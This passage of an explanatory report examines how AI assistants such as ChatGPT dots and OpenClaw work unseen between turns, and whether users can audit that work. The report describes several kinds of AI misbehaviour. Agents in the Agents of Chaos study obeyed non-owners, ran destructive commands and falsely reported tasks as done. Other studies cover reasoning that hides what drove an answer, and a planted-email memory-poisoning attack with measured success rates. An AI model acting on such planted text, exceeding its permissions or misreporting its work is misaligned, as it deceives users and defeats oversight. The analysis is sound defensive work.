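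A panel that the user opens when she likes would not interrupt her, but the tenant can correct the assumption about Thursday only if she looks at the panel that evening. An assistant could ask her about the few assumptions that would cause serious problems if wrong and leave the rest in the panel. Asking "Are you home on Thursday?" achieves most of what Liu and colleagues want without displaying any thinking.

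Continuous thinking is also expensive, since every new thought requires running the model again. To save money, a designer could run the model once an hour and release its text a line at a time. Users might see no difference from continuous thinking, just as the travel site's search looked the same whatever was happening behind it.

Misplaced trust is harder to prevent through design, because a display of constant activity may persuade the user to stop checking. If the tenant sees her assistant "reviewing today's messages" all afternoon, she sees less reason to open her mailbox, even if the assistant is reading the wrong folder.

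A chatbot can easily give the impression of an inner life. Several people who saw the empathetic panel in Cox and colleagues' experiment compared the chatbot to a friend, and one said the pause "made the conversation feel more real and human". Others called it fake or patronising. Cox and colleagues also describe earlier work on a mental-health chatbot that showed short reflections, such as "That makes me sad", in place of the usual typing indicator. These reflections made people rate the chatbot as more empathetic.

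Inner Thoughts aimed partly to make its characters seem human, and its evaluation scored this. In one sample chat, a character says it is a yoga instructor. In another, a character saves a thought about its morning run until somebody mentions the weather. These details are invented, which is harmless in dialogue for simulated characters. In an assistant's idle display, however, a line such as "Still thinking about your boiler" would suggest continuous thought, even if the model had run only twice, for a minute each time, half an hour apart.

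### Whether the text matches the processing

Even honest raw reasoning may not explain what the model did. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a question. If this changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is not fully faithful.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and others at Anthropic, had already shown that such omissions occur. Palod and colleagues cite it as evidence that models are not always faithful to their written reasoning. They also cite experiments in which models could reach the right answer even when the intermediate text meant nothing to a reader. Writing the text can therefore improve the answer without showing readers how the model reached it.

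Newer models have not removed the problem. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and other researchers at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. An earlier UK AI Security Institute report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might become harder. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this was happening. Recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

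This research is about specialists who monitor models for dangerous behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for such monitoring to work, and failure to meet any one of them can defeat it. An ordinary user reading on a phone is in a weaker position than those specialists because she usually gets a summary, so she also depends on the summary being accurate.

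Checking a mailbox takes so little reasoning that a model can probably decide a newsletter is unimportant without writing anything down. Users therefore can't tell from the absence of displayed reasoning whether the model considered the email or skipped it.

### What an idle-time display could prove

The claims a user might draw from a display need different kinds of evidence.

| What the tenant might conclude | What would support it |
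|---|---|
| A check ran at two o'clock | Start and finish times recorded by the software |
| It read her new email | A record of the request to the mailbox and the messages it returned |
| The model noticed the landlord's email | Raw reasoning that mentions it |
| The email was unimportant for the reason given | Little: the stated reason may not be the real one |
| No important email had arrived | Her own look at the mailbox, or a second check |
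| The assistant had been thinking all afternoon | Records of runs covering the afternoon |
| The assistant cares about her boiler | Nothing on a display |

An action list does better than displayed reasoning on the first two claims, as long as it comes from the software's log and not from the model. All of this also assumes the company reports honestly on its system, since the tenant can't inspect the servers.

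She can test the result, though, by asking a friend to email her about the boiler and seeing whether the assistant reports it after the next check. One success shows that the path from the mailbox to her phone worked that time. Ten successes in a row would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for similar emails, at 95% confidence. The test emails also have to resemble real ones, because an assistant that catches "Boiler repair on Thursday" may miss an email with the subject line "Hi".

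## What consumer products do between turns, and how rarely they show it

The tenant would need fewer test emails if her assistant showed her the checks that found nothing. Whether it does depends on the product. OpenAI has a long public record of background work, having offered ChatGPT users three main kinds in a little over 14 months. Pulse prepared a set of cards every night, scheduled tasks replaced it, and dots look for things to do.

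### ChatGPT Pulse

OpenAI released Pulse on 25 September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers on mobile. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a nightly run in which the model looked through a user's saved memories, past chats and feedback, then researched topics that might be useful. The user got the results the next day as illustrated cards. One student who tested Pulse had been planning time off during a grant period in Taiwan. He got a card with advice to fit his plans to the release dates of train tickets, which he said he would never have looked up himself.

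OpenAI set Pulse to run once a day on a timer. The model had more freedom in each run than in an ordinary scheduled task, because the user did not have to give it a subject. People still seem to have got more out of Pulse when they gave it one. Many students in OpenAI's test group began to find it useful once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see.

Pulse left little room for a run that produced no updates. OpenAI promised a new set every morning, and the model could use the news if a user's chats contained nothing new. OpenAI's help page for the product, *ChatGPT Pulse*, lists news and trends among the sources, including subjects close to ones the user had already explored. The model could therefore fill the cards easily, but users would not necessarily want them. OpenAI warned that a user might get tips for a project they had already finished, which Pulse could have left out if it had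 been free to show nothing.

Pulse let users see roughly what the model would work on overnight and change it beforehand, whereas a log covers only what has already happened. A sample screen ends with "That's all for today", a list of three subjects for the next morning and a question about what else the user would like to see. OpenAI aimed to include any request made before 10 p.m. in the next morning's set.

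Turning off "Show Pulse in new chats" removed Pulse only from the main window, and the user could still open it from the sidebar. To disable Pulse, the user had to stop ChatGPT from using memories in its suggestions. If the user changed only the first setting, the cards were hidden from the main window but the nightly research presumably continued.

OpenAI planned to extend Pulse to Plus users and eventually to everyone, but on 17 June 2026, when only Pro users had access, it announced that Pulse would close in 14 days. The company said it had learned that proactive features work best when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer. It also reported "strong engagement" with scheduled tasks after adding them to Pulse, but gave no usage figures for the cards.

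### Scheduled tasks after Pulse

On the day it announced the closure, OpenAI also updated scheduled tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, monitoring tasks can search the web and connected apps, and they notify the user only when there is something worth reporting. Pulse, by contrast, had something to show every morning.

A new page called Scheduled lists the user's active tasks and when each will run next. The user can pause, resume, edit or delete them there. OpenAI doesn't mention a list of past checks in its announcement. Suppose the tenant opens the page at 2:20 to look at the task monitoring her landlord's email, and sees that the next check is at three. If she returns at 3:05 and the page lists the next check at four, the scheduler has probably scheduled the next check, but she still can't tell whether the three o'clock check read her mailbox, failed to sign in or never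 started.

OpenAI also pauses some unattended tasks after a period of inactivity. This avoids running tasks that nobody wants, but it works poorly for monitoring. Someone waiting for news of a rare event has no reason to open the app until the news comes, so the software may not be able to distinguish a task the user still wants from one they have abandoned. It is unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI notifies users when a task pauses.

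Users can choose a broad window, such as the morning, instead of an exact time. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model or another part of the system then picks the minute, so the feature is poor evidence that the model sets its own pace.

On 29 September, OpenAI let events in more connected apps start tasks, such as writing a summary whenever new information arrives in a channel. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes a related feature that sends the event to an existing conversation, where ChatGPT might receive new messages from a Slack channel and continue its earlier work. The user can look for signs of that work in the conversation, although an update that needs no reply might leave little to see.

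### Dots

OpenAI launched dots on the same day, at its developer conference. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes each dot as a colourful, fuzzy character that the user can name. Each dot uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and can connect to any of more than 4,000 apps. Its computer and browser run on OpenAI's servers, so it can keep working while the user's laptop is closed.

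A dot does two kinds of work between turns. The first begins with a goal from the user, but later stages may happen days after the conversation. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* gives examples such as a presentation that the dot updates as new information comes in and an app that it changes and tests.

The second kind is what OpenAI calls proactive research. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that when the user isn't working with the dot, it "looks for ways to help in the background". It does this by reading the connected apps with read-only tools. Reynar's article is on the blog of a company that sells its own workflow software, but the quoted wording is OpenAI's. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations.

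The user's absence is the closest thing to a trigger in OpenAI's description. The description doesn't specify how often the research runs, how long it lasts, or whether the model or a schedule determines this. Under that description, a dot could read the tenant's mailbox every ten minutes or once a night. If the landlord writes at noon about a plumber coming at two, a nightly check would be too late.

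Although the research uses read-only tools, it can lead to actions that require more than read access. For example, an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Only noticing the missing invoice could be done with read access alone.

In its December announcement, OpenAI gives household examples. A dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also see that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves.

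The television example implies many checks that the announcement doesn't mention. If the price falls three weeks after the purchase, the dot finds nothing 20 times before it finds the discount if it checks daily, and 503 times if it checks hourly. OpenAI describes only the check that finds the discount, and the user may hear about only that one too.

The dot's findings reach the user in several places. Users can message it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and on 28 October OpenAI began a beta test of text messages for Pro users in the United States. The dot also starts text conversations itself, to send "updates that may be relevant for you". That standard is looser than the one for monitoring tasks, "something worth reporting", though the difference may be only in the wording. A text message also interrupts the user more than a card that waits in an app.

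Users can pause OpenAI's dots at any time. The launch-day guide to safeguards, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026), already had a section on following the dots' work. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a more specific feature, an activity view that shows background work and lets users monitor, stop or redirect their dots' tasks (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

This is the closest any of OpenAI's three products has come to showing users the work it does between turns. Ortiz's description fits tasks in progress best, since nobody can stop or redirect a finished one. A mailbox check may take less than a minute, so if the view lists only current work, the tenant would have to open it during that minute to see the check. If the view also keeps finished runs, including those with no result, millions of people would be able to see null cycles.

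At launch, dots were available to adults on Pro and Business Premium in supported markets. OpenAI initially excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Ortiz attributes the delay to regulatory approvals. The December update added those countries and brought dots to Plus subscribers worldwide at no extra cost. For the first month after launch, dots didn't count against the allowance in eligible plans, and OpenAI promised to publish usage terms afterwards.

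### Smaller jobs that users may not notice

Some background work is not presented through a character or a page of its own. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began automatically updating ChatGPT's memories to remove stale and contradictory entries, a form of memory consolidation, starting with Plus and Pro users in the United States. OpenAI's release note does not specify whether the model does this during a reply or after it. Users can read the resulting summary and highlight a passage to correct it, even if they can't see the updating itself. If the model reviews a user's memories and changes nothing, the user has no new text to read.

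Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, gained a feature in October that predicts the user's next message. After Codex replies, a suggestion may appear in the message box, and the user can accept it with the Tab key. Because the suggestion appears before the user sends anything new, the model seems to be working between turns. If the box stays empty, the model may have had no good suggestion, failed, or never run, and the user can't tell which.

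With the 7 October update to ChatGPT, GPT-6 can begin an answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then add findings without another prompt. This work belongs to the user turn because the user's question started it, although the user sees the answer grow in a way that looks like work between turns.

### OpenClaw and the commercial rivals

OpenClaw shows much more of what it does between turns, through its status indicator and run history. Its code is also public, so anyone who can read it can check what the software does with an empty reply. But users have to install the program, keep it running and pay for any outside model it calls.

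Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, groups dots with OpenClaw, Muse, Instinct and Grok Bots. He thinks people who already rely on Muse, Instinct or Grok Bots probably have little reason to switch unless they also use ChatGPT or Codex heavily. That suggests the products are similar from the user's side, but it isn't evidence that they wake their models in the same way or keep the same records.

Oracle AI, a small vendor, advertises 8,640 thoughts a day, or one every ten seconds. The number proves little, even if it is accurate. It is 180 times the number of daily runs in a half-hourly heartbeat, and would cost about $5,184 a month at the token count and price used for that heartbeat. Each "thought" would therefore have to be far shorter or cheaper than a mailbox check. To assess the claim, a buyer would need to know how many model calls there were, what each one read, and whether any of them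 changed what the assistant did later.

### The products side by side

In the table, "not disclosed" means the launch post and help page for Pulse don't mention the point. "Unclear" means the descriptions above fit more than one answer.

| Product | What starts a run | Who sets the pace | Activity log | Are null cycles shown? | Off switch | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse (retired) | A nightly timer | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; new cards promised every morning | Yes, in settings | Pro |
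| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | A timer or an event in an app | The user or the event, within OpenAI's limits | Page of active tasks and next run times; past runs unclear | No notification; other traces unclear | Pause or delete | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise in the June 2026 rollout, with different limits |
| Dots | A goal, a scheduled check or the user's absence | Unclear | Activity view, announced 2 December 2026 | Unclear | Pause | Plus, Pro and work plans |
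| OpenClaw's periodic check | A timer, normally every 30 minutes | The user | Run history | Yes, by a status sign; messages optional | Yes, in settings | Open source |
| Claude Code's self-paced loop | A wake-up set by the model | The model, between one minute and one hour | A line in the terminal after each pass | Yes | Ends after seven days at the latest | Programmers' tool |

Only the system in the last row has both a model that sets its own pace and a visible null cycle, and a programmer has to start it. OpenClaw shows the null cycle but runs on a schedule. None of the three OpenAI products clearly has both features, although dots might.

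The table leaves out Meta's Muse, SpaceXAI's Grok Bots, Instinct, Anthropic's Claude Duet, Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's agents. Shipper's comparison covers what some of them are for, but not how they log a check that finds nothing. Marking each one "not disclosed" would wrongly suggest that the makers' documents don't cover this. Any of these products could have a better activity log than dots, and one of them could already pass every test in the table.

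### Missing from the product or only from the documents

OpenAI tells users that a scheduled monitoring task notifies them only when it has something to report, so a check that finds nothing normally sends no notification. The app could still show the time of the last check somewhere. With dots, even the lack of a notification is uncertain, because a user could presumably ask for a message after every check and get one.

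Companies also have little reason to announce a line such as "Checked at 2:00, nothing new," because it would do little to persuade people to try the product. Such lines are therefore likely to be more common in products than in announcements. The evidence better supports the claim that OpenAI rarely advertises them than the claim that it rarely builds them.

A ChatGPT subscriber could test in an afternoon whether the app shows null cycles, the scheduled runs that find nothing. She could ask ChatGPT to check her mailbox every hour for a message from a spare account she owns, send nothing for four hours, and then look at the Scheduled page and the task's own conversation. Four run times with empty results would mean that null cycles are visible. If she finds only the time of the next run, they are not visible, at least in that version of the app, provided the task ran at all. She could check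 this by sending the message from the spare account and seeing whether the task reports it.

The same test is harder with a dot, since nobody tells it what to look for. A person could connect a new, empty mailbox and check whether it ever appears in the activity view. A blank view would still be ambiguous, because the dot might read an empty mailbox less often than a busy one.

### What reviewers saw and what they couldn't see

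Shipper's dot reads his email, works in Slack and sorts incoming requests, so he can deal with them without opening his inbox. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time would clash with a meeting request he hadn't read. During a few days of testing, the dot became his main way of using ChatGPT.

He still found it too buggy to recommend. Permissions and dropped messages were frequent problems, and the dot often couldn't connect to the browser inside the app. He and the dot also got confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in his browser or in a separate conversation. He expected OpenAI to fix many of these faults within a week or two, and advised most people to wait until then.

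Dropped messages are a particular problem for background work, because a lost alert looks the same to the user as a check that found nothing. Shipper could count the messages he was waiting for, but not alerts he didn't know about. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reported that Dots also stumbled in a live demonstration, where an audience could see it.

Two later reviews are more favourable. Ortiz, who had been one of the biggest sceptics of proactive agents, opened the dots tab by chance and set up a dot. She began to get notifications without giving it further instructions, and they "honestly amazed" her. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*, Graham Barlow reports that his dot spotted something he had completely missed. He thinks the best thing about it is what it does without being asked.

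These are real successes, but reviewers see successes much more easily than failures. Ortiz mentions no useless notifications and doesn't count the useful ones, so readers can't tell from her account what share of them were useful. She also couldn't easily find out what the dot had read and wrongly dismissed.

Journalists may also have more use for a dot than most people do. Shipper had unread requests in Slack, email to sort and a flight to change, so his dot had plenty to find. The tenant has only one landlord, so a dot would have less to find for her. False alerts make up a larger share of all alerts when real events are rare, so software that delights a busy editor could be a nuisance to the tenant.

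Unwanted suggestions are better documented for Pulse, where OpenAI itself gave the example of tips for a project the user had already finished. A model can make this mistake even when it reads old chats correctly, for example if the user talked about building a shed but never mentioned finishing it. A dot with access to email and calendars has a better chance of detecting that a project is finished, though many finished projects leave no trace in either.

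### Why an empty check stays out of sight

The amount of compute that background work needs explains who gets it better than it explains what users see of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots went first to Pro subscribers because the feature is compute-intensive and because a limited launch would show how people used it. Sixty-four days later, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers, crediting efficiency gains. The hourly limit on scheduled tasks and the automatic pauses are also consistent with a need to limit compute.

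But by the time a check comes back empty, the company has already paid for it, and recording the result takes no further model call. At 500 characters each, the records of 48 daily checks would total 24,000 characters, while the model might read nearly four million characters during those checks. The timing doesn't fit a cost explanation either, because OpenAI announced the activity view on the same day it opened dots to a much cheaper plan, when concern about cost should have been highest.

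Cost could still matter indirectly. A full record would show subscribers how much of their allowance went on checks that found nothing, and some would turn the checks off. There is no evidence that this worries OpenAI, and it would be a poor reason to hide the record, because a subscriber paying for 20 fruitless checks of a television's price might reasonably want to know.

The evidence that products stay quiet to avoid interrupting users is more direct. OpenAI lists "more useful notifications" among the aims of its June update and promises to notify users only when something is worth reporting. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) raised the problem when Pulse appeared, doubting that everyone would want a proactive chatbot and recalling Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unrequested help in Microsoft Office. A message after every check that found nothing would be a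 similar interruption. Avoiding interruption explains the missing messages well, but a line on a page that users open when they choose would not interrupt them.

The wish to keep a model's reasoning private does not explain a missing log either. A useful record of a check that found nothing needs only the time, the sources and the result, which expose less reasoning than a display of the model's idle thoughts would. Privacy becomes relevant when the user wants to know what the model considered and rejected. The tenant most needs the line "Read the landlord's email and judged it unimportant", but it reveals a judgment that the company might prefer not to defend.

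OpenAI already builds detailed logs for other purposes. In August it released Computer History, an optional feature that keeps a timeline of the user's activity in chosen apps and websites on their Mac. Users can view the timeline and delete items from it. In September OpenAI added a security history that gives the time, location and device for each sign-in. It should not be much harder to show users when the assistant last read their mail.

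Whether demand is weak is hard to judge, because the evidence concerns proactive help in general. Pulse closed after about nine months without expanding beyond Pro, which doesn't suggest great success. But OpenAI moved its function into scheduled tasks and then launched a more ambitious proactive product within three months, so it evidently still expected people to want proactive help. Early use of dots is also weak evidence, because use in the first month didn't count towards anyone's allowance.

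Even strong demand for dots would not show that people want to see checks that found nothing. Most users would probably never ask for a list of those checks, just as few people ask for a list of days when their smoke alarm detected no smoke. They do want to know whether the alarm's battery works. OpenAI's activity view suggests that the company sees some demand for following background work, but a view of current tasks meets a different need from a record of checks that found nothing.

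Security gives companies a reason to restrict what a background run may do, because an agent that reads email and web pages can come across hidden instructions. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it. Limiting these runs to read-only research is a sensible response. Security seems a weaker reason for hiding a run from the account's owner. A detailed log could help an intruder who had taken over the account, but that intruder could also read the email. The log might also give the owner the first sign of trouble, such as an entry showing that the assistant opened an unfamiliar site at three in the morning.

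The way companies sell these products may matter more than any of the five. In all of OpenAI's examples, the product finds something, such as a higher bill, a cheaper television or a calendar clash. An accurate log for a quiet household would mostly show checks that found nothing. People who watched the mock dating site search hard and then produce a poor match rated it lower than people who had not watched, and a designer who knew that result might well leave the empty checks out. This is a guess about motive, and a company could test it by showing half its users the time of the last check and comparing how many in each half keep the feature on.

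## The safety of agents that act while nobody is watching

A hidden run does the user little harm if it checks something and finds nothing, but it may do a lot if it goes wrong. Someone who watches an assistant fill in a form can stop it when it enters the wrong date. If it makes the same mistake overnight, nobody is there to stop it, and later runs may build on the mistake. An assistant with a half-hourly heartbeat runs 16 times during an eight-hour night.

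Some safeguards depend on a person being present. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, a feature that operates websites for the user, describes a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. In a background run, such a rule can only block or delay the work. OpenAI also advises people to keep monitoring the agent, which they can't do if it runs while they sleep.

The user's absence also changes what the model reads. In an ordinary chat, the user chooses much of the text, by pasting in a letter or asking for a search. An agent that checks a mailbox reads whatever strangers send, including messages its user would have deleted unopened. The model receives its instructions and the email together as text, with no reliable barrier between them. In a prompt injection, the email contains an instruction and the model wrongly follows it. An email without instructions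 can also do harm if the model treats false information in it as true.

### From a planted email to a wrong answer

On Monday a fraudster posing as the landlord's letting agent emails the tenant, telling her to pay her rent into a new bank account from next month. She doesn't open the email, but her assistant reads it during the two o'clock check.

The email contains no instructions for the model, so a filter that looks for prompt injections may not flag it. Rent isn't due for three weeks, so the model returns NO_REPLY to indicate that nothing needs attention yet, and the software hides that reply. If background checks run in the same conversation as the user's chat, as OpenClaw's heartbeat did by default, the text of the email is now part of that conversation.

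One evening, a user plans a birthday dinner with the assistant and asks it to save anything useful from the day. It saves her friend's favourite restaurant and the new account number for her rent, but doesn't note that the number came from an email nobody had verified. When the conversation later resets, only the notes remain. If the assistant consolidates its notes in the background, a rewrite could remove any remaining sign of doubt about the number.

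On Friday week she sets up the payment and asks which account to use. The assistant gives her the fraudster's account number as confidently as it would give her own address. If she had read the email herself, she might have noticed the odd sender and phoned the landlord. Instead, she gets the number from an assistant she trusts, with no source attached.

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a similar example, in which an email that appears to come from a colleague recommends a particular version of some software. They describe a path from exposure to memory to behaviour, and they measured how often false information travels the whole path.

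### How often the false note survives

The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network used mostly by AI agents, so they could plant false posts without misleading anyone's real assistant. Their five OpenClaw agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in personality, from cheerful to sceptical. Of the nine false posts, three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted invented financial services with a hidden weakness, and three cited academic papers that don't exist.

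In the first experiment, an agent read a post during a heartbeat and was then immediately asked a user's question on the same subject. When a moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed with it, the agents gave the misleading answer 47% of the time, averaged over the five personalities. The bold agent did so 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. Agreement in the comments, which anyone with several accounts can fake, mattered more than the poster's rank.

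Access to web search lowered the average only to 44%. Sometimes the agents didn't search, and sometimes they searched and still believed the post. On the financial questions, the bold agent's rate rose from 67% to 92%. The services were fictional, so a search couldn't find the truth about them. Judging by the percentages, each figure comes from only 12 runs, so the rise could be due to chance.

The second experiment is closer to the tenant's case. After the heartbeat, the agent did some ordinary work, and the user asked it, more or less firmly, to save what it had learned. In a new session, the user then asked a question whose answer the false post could affect. In a third experiment, the researchers hid the false post among 19 harmless ones. The table gives the results for runs without web search.

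| User's request to save | One post: saved | One post: wrong answer later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: wrong answer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Instruction to review the session and update the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

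Web search helped more here than in the first experiment. It reduced the highest rate of wrong answers from 75.6% to 42.2% with one post, and from 17.8% to 11.1% with 20 posts.

The zeros in the top row are encouraging because the agents saved nothing false unless the user asked them to save something. But the zeros may not hold for assistants that update their memory automatically. OpenClaw could also be set up to do this, with a model deciding what to keep before it condensed a long conversation.

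Nine posts and five agents make 45 runs per condition, which fits the percentages. The 17.8% in the bottom right corner is therefore eight wrong answers, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Mixing the false post with harmless ones reduced wrong answers mainly by making the agents less likely to save it. When agents did save it after the strongest request, it led to a wrong answer in 34 of 41 runs with one post and in eight of 13 runs with 20 posts.

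Even the low rates could be enough for an attacker, who doesn't care which users are misled. If 10,000 agents read a post and 4.4% of them later repeated it, 440 people would get a wrong answer. That assumes every user casually asks the agent to save things and later raises the post's subject. More users are likely to raise a common subject, such as paying rent, than to ask about one particular software package.

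These rates don't describe current products. Zhang and colleagues tested one small model in the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. OpenClaw later began removing empty heartbeat replies from the conversation record, and has since retired that heartbeat. The same small model also judged whether each answer was misleading, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. A stronger model might be misled by the posts less often, but the weakness can still exist in any assistant that reads strangers' text in the background, saves some of it, and later answers from memory.

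### Runaway processes and other failures

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers sent agents both ordinary requests and attacks. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, and could run commands on their computers.

The study presents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without control. Unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't.

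*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) counts six agents and sixteen cases in the study, including some failed attacks. In one case, an agent refused injected instructions at least 14 times in a row. In another, an agent detected a forged email, and in a third, agents warned each other about suspicious requests without being told to. The researchers were looking for failures and described cases instead of measuring rates, so the tenant can't use the study to estimate how likely her own assistant is to fail in an ordinary week.

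Uncontrolled resource use is especially relevant to background work. A user who is present would usually notice a runaway process, but in the background it can continue because nothing stops it. Two assistants could start one by accident. For example, a tenant's assistant emails a plumber's assistant to confirm an appointment. The email wakes the plumber's assistant, which replies with thanks, and the reply wakes the tenant's assistant, which answers in turn. The exchange continues this way, although no single run looks wrong.

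If this woke the tenant's assistant every ten seconds for eight hours, the assistant would run 2,880 times. At the earlier figures of 20,000 tokens per run and $1 per million tokens, the night would cost $57.60. OpenClaw's 30-second minimum between event-triggered runs would reduce that to $19.20, and OpenAI's maximum of 30 runs an hour would reduce it to $4.80. But even then, the plumber could receive 240 emails overnight. A better limit would let one email thread wake the assistant only three or four times after the user last took part.

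### What the safeguards for dots stop

Dots can access more than a mailbox. Ortiz reports that they can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. Plus subscribers in the United States can also use Wallet, a feature for making purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. OpenAI's safeguards have to cover all of this access, including when a dot does work the user didn't ask for.

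Reynar describes dots using read-only tools for proactive research. These tools can't send an email, delete a file or move an appointment, so an injected instruction to delete the tenant's mail would fail during this research even if the model tried to obey it. The scheduled checks Southern mentions may not all have the same limit.

Read-only access does not protect against the email about the rent, because the fraudster only needs the dot to read it. The restriction covers the apps, but the model may still remember what it has read. OpenAI says a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work. If a dot can save a false account number during background research, it can repeat the number in a later conversation, when the read-only limit no longer matters.

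Approval rules apply when the dot is about to act. The user chooses what it may do alone, and OpenAI's guide to the safeguards has a section on setting preferences with "Custom Rules". In the television example, the dot starts the refund request only after the user approves. If a stranger's email contained instructions to spend money, a rule like this would stop a dot from following them, as long as the user reads the request before approving it.

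Asking for approval would not help the tenant if she already believed the false number. She might ask her dot to pay the rent, see the right amount going to what looks like the letting agent, and approve. A rule can also be too broad. If she lets the dot answer her landlord's emails on its own, it will also answer someone who successfully poses as the landlord.

The guide also describes "a separate check before dots act". This check could catch an action that doesn't fit what the user wanted, such as forwarding her whole mailbox to an unknown address while searching for flights. It is less likely to catch a payment she requested that is wrong only because of an old note. And if the check applies only to actions, the dot can still give her the false number in an answer and leave her to make the payment herself.

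The protected workspace is the dot's own computer on OpenAI's servers. If the dot runs a destructive command there, like those in *Agents of Chaos*, the files on the user's laptop should be safe. But the dot reaches her email, calendar and bank account through connected apps and signed-in websites, so isolating its computer doesn't protect them.

Secure sign-ins close part of that gap. According to OpenAI's release notes, the model never sees the user's password in ChatGPT Work's browser, so a hostile web page can't trick the model into revealing it. But the browser may stay signed in for future tasks. If sign-ins for dots work the same way, a later run could misuse an account without knowing the password.

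These safeguards are worth having, and together they should make it much harder for one malicious email to cause an immediate disaster. But none of them clearly covers the moment when the dot saves an unchecked claim as a note.

### When people stop reading approval requests

Approval works only if the person giving it pays attention. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the makers of the programming tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak warn that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. They have a reason to stress this problem, since they are introducing a product that asks less often, but the problem is familiar from cookie notices.

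Some users go further and turn the requests off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in Codex. In the default mode, Codex can read files and work freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox, but must ask before doing anything outside it. Many of the requests are for routine network connections or simple scripts. Frustrated by these requests, some programmers switch to Full Access, where the environment enforces no rules.

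OpenAI's answer was to have a second agent review the requests. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. At ten seconds per request, a person would have needed two hours to review all 720, but only half a minute for the three that reached the user.

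The reviewing agent approved 99% of requests. That figure covers the agent's approvals, not people's, and doesn't show how good the decisions were. If 1% of the actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, but so would one that refused 1% at random. Likewise, a high approval rate among people doesn't by itself prove that they have stopped reading the requests. To test either kind of reviewer, researchers would have to slip in some requests that should be refused and count how many are approved. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewing agent did well on tests with dangerous actions and catches many, though not necessarily all, of the actions people would want stopped.

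Asking for approval less often can also help users catch more harmful actions. Suppose one user gets 50 requests a day and reads a fifth of them carefully, while another gets only the five that the software rates riskiest and reads 90% of those carefully. If careful reading always reveals a harmful action, the first user catches 20% of the harmful actions, and the second catches 72% if her five requests include 80% of them. She catches more than the first user as long as her requests include more than about 22% of the harmful actions.

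A household assistant will usually need fewer approvals than a coding agent. Shipper complained of frequent permission problems after a few days with his dot, but he was using it for a busy job. The tenant may get two requests a week, few enough to read properly. Timing is more likely to be a problem for her. In ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks, an action that needs approval pauses until the user reviews it. If several emails arrive overnight, she may find all the requests together in the morning when she is late for work.

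### Whether a log would reveal the mistake

Suppose the tenant has let her assistant fill in online forms by itself. One night it mixes up two addresses and, without asking her, reports her neighbour's flat to the council for a dangerous boiler. She learns of the mistake only when the council phones two months later.

That delay leaves a lot of time for further mistakes. An agent with a half-hourly heartbeat runs roughly 2,900 times in two months, and a false note saved in the first run could affect all the others.

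A visible log would have helped only if a person or program had checked the right entry. Zhang and colleagues point out that even when OpenClaw keeps a transcript of its heartbeats, ordinary users may never read it.

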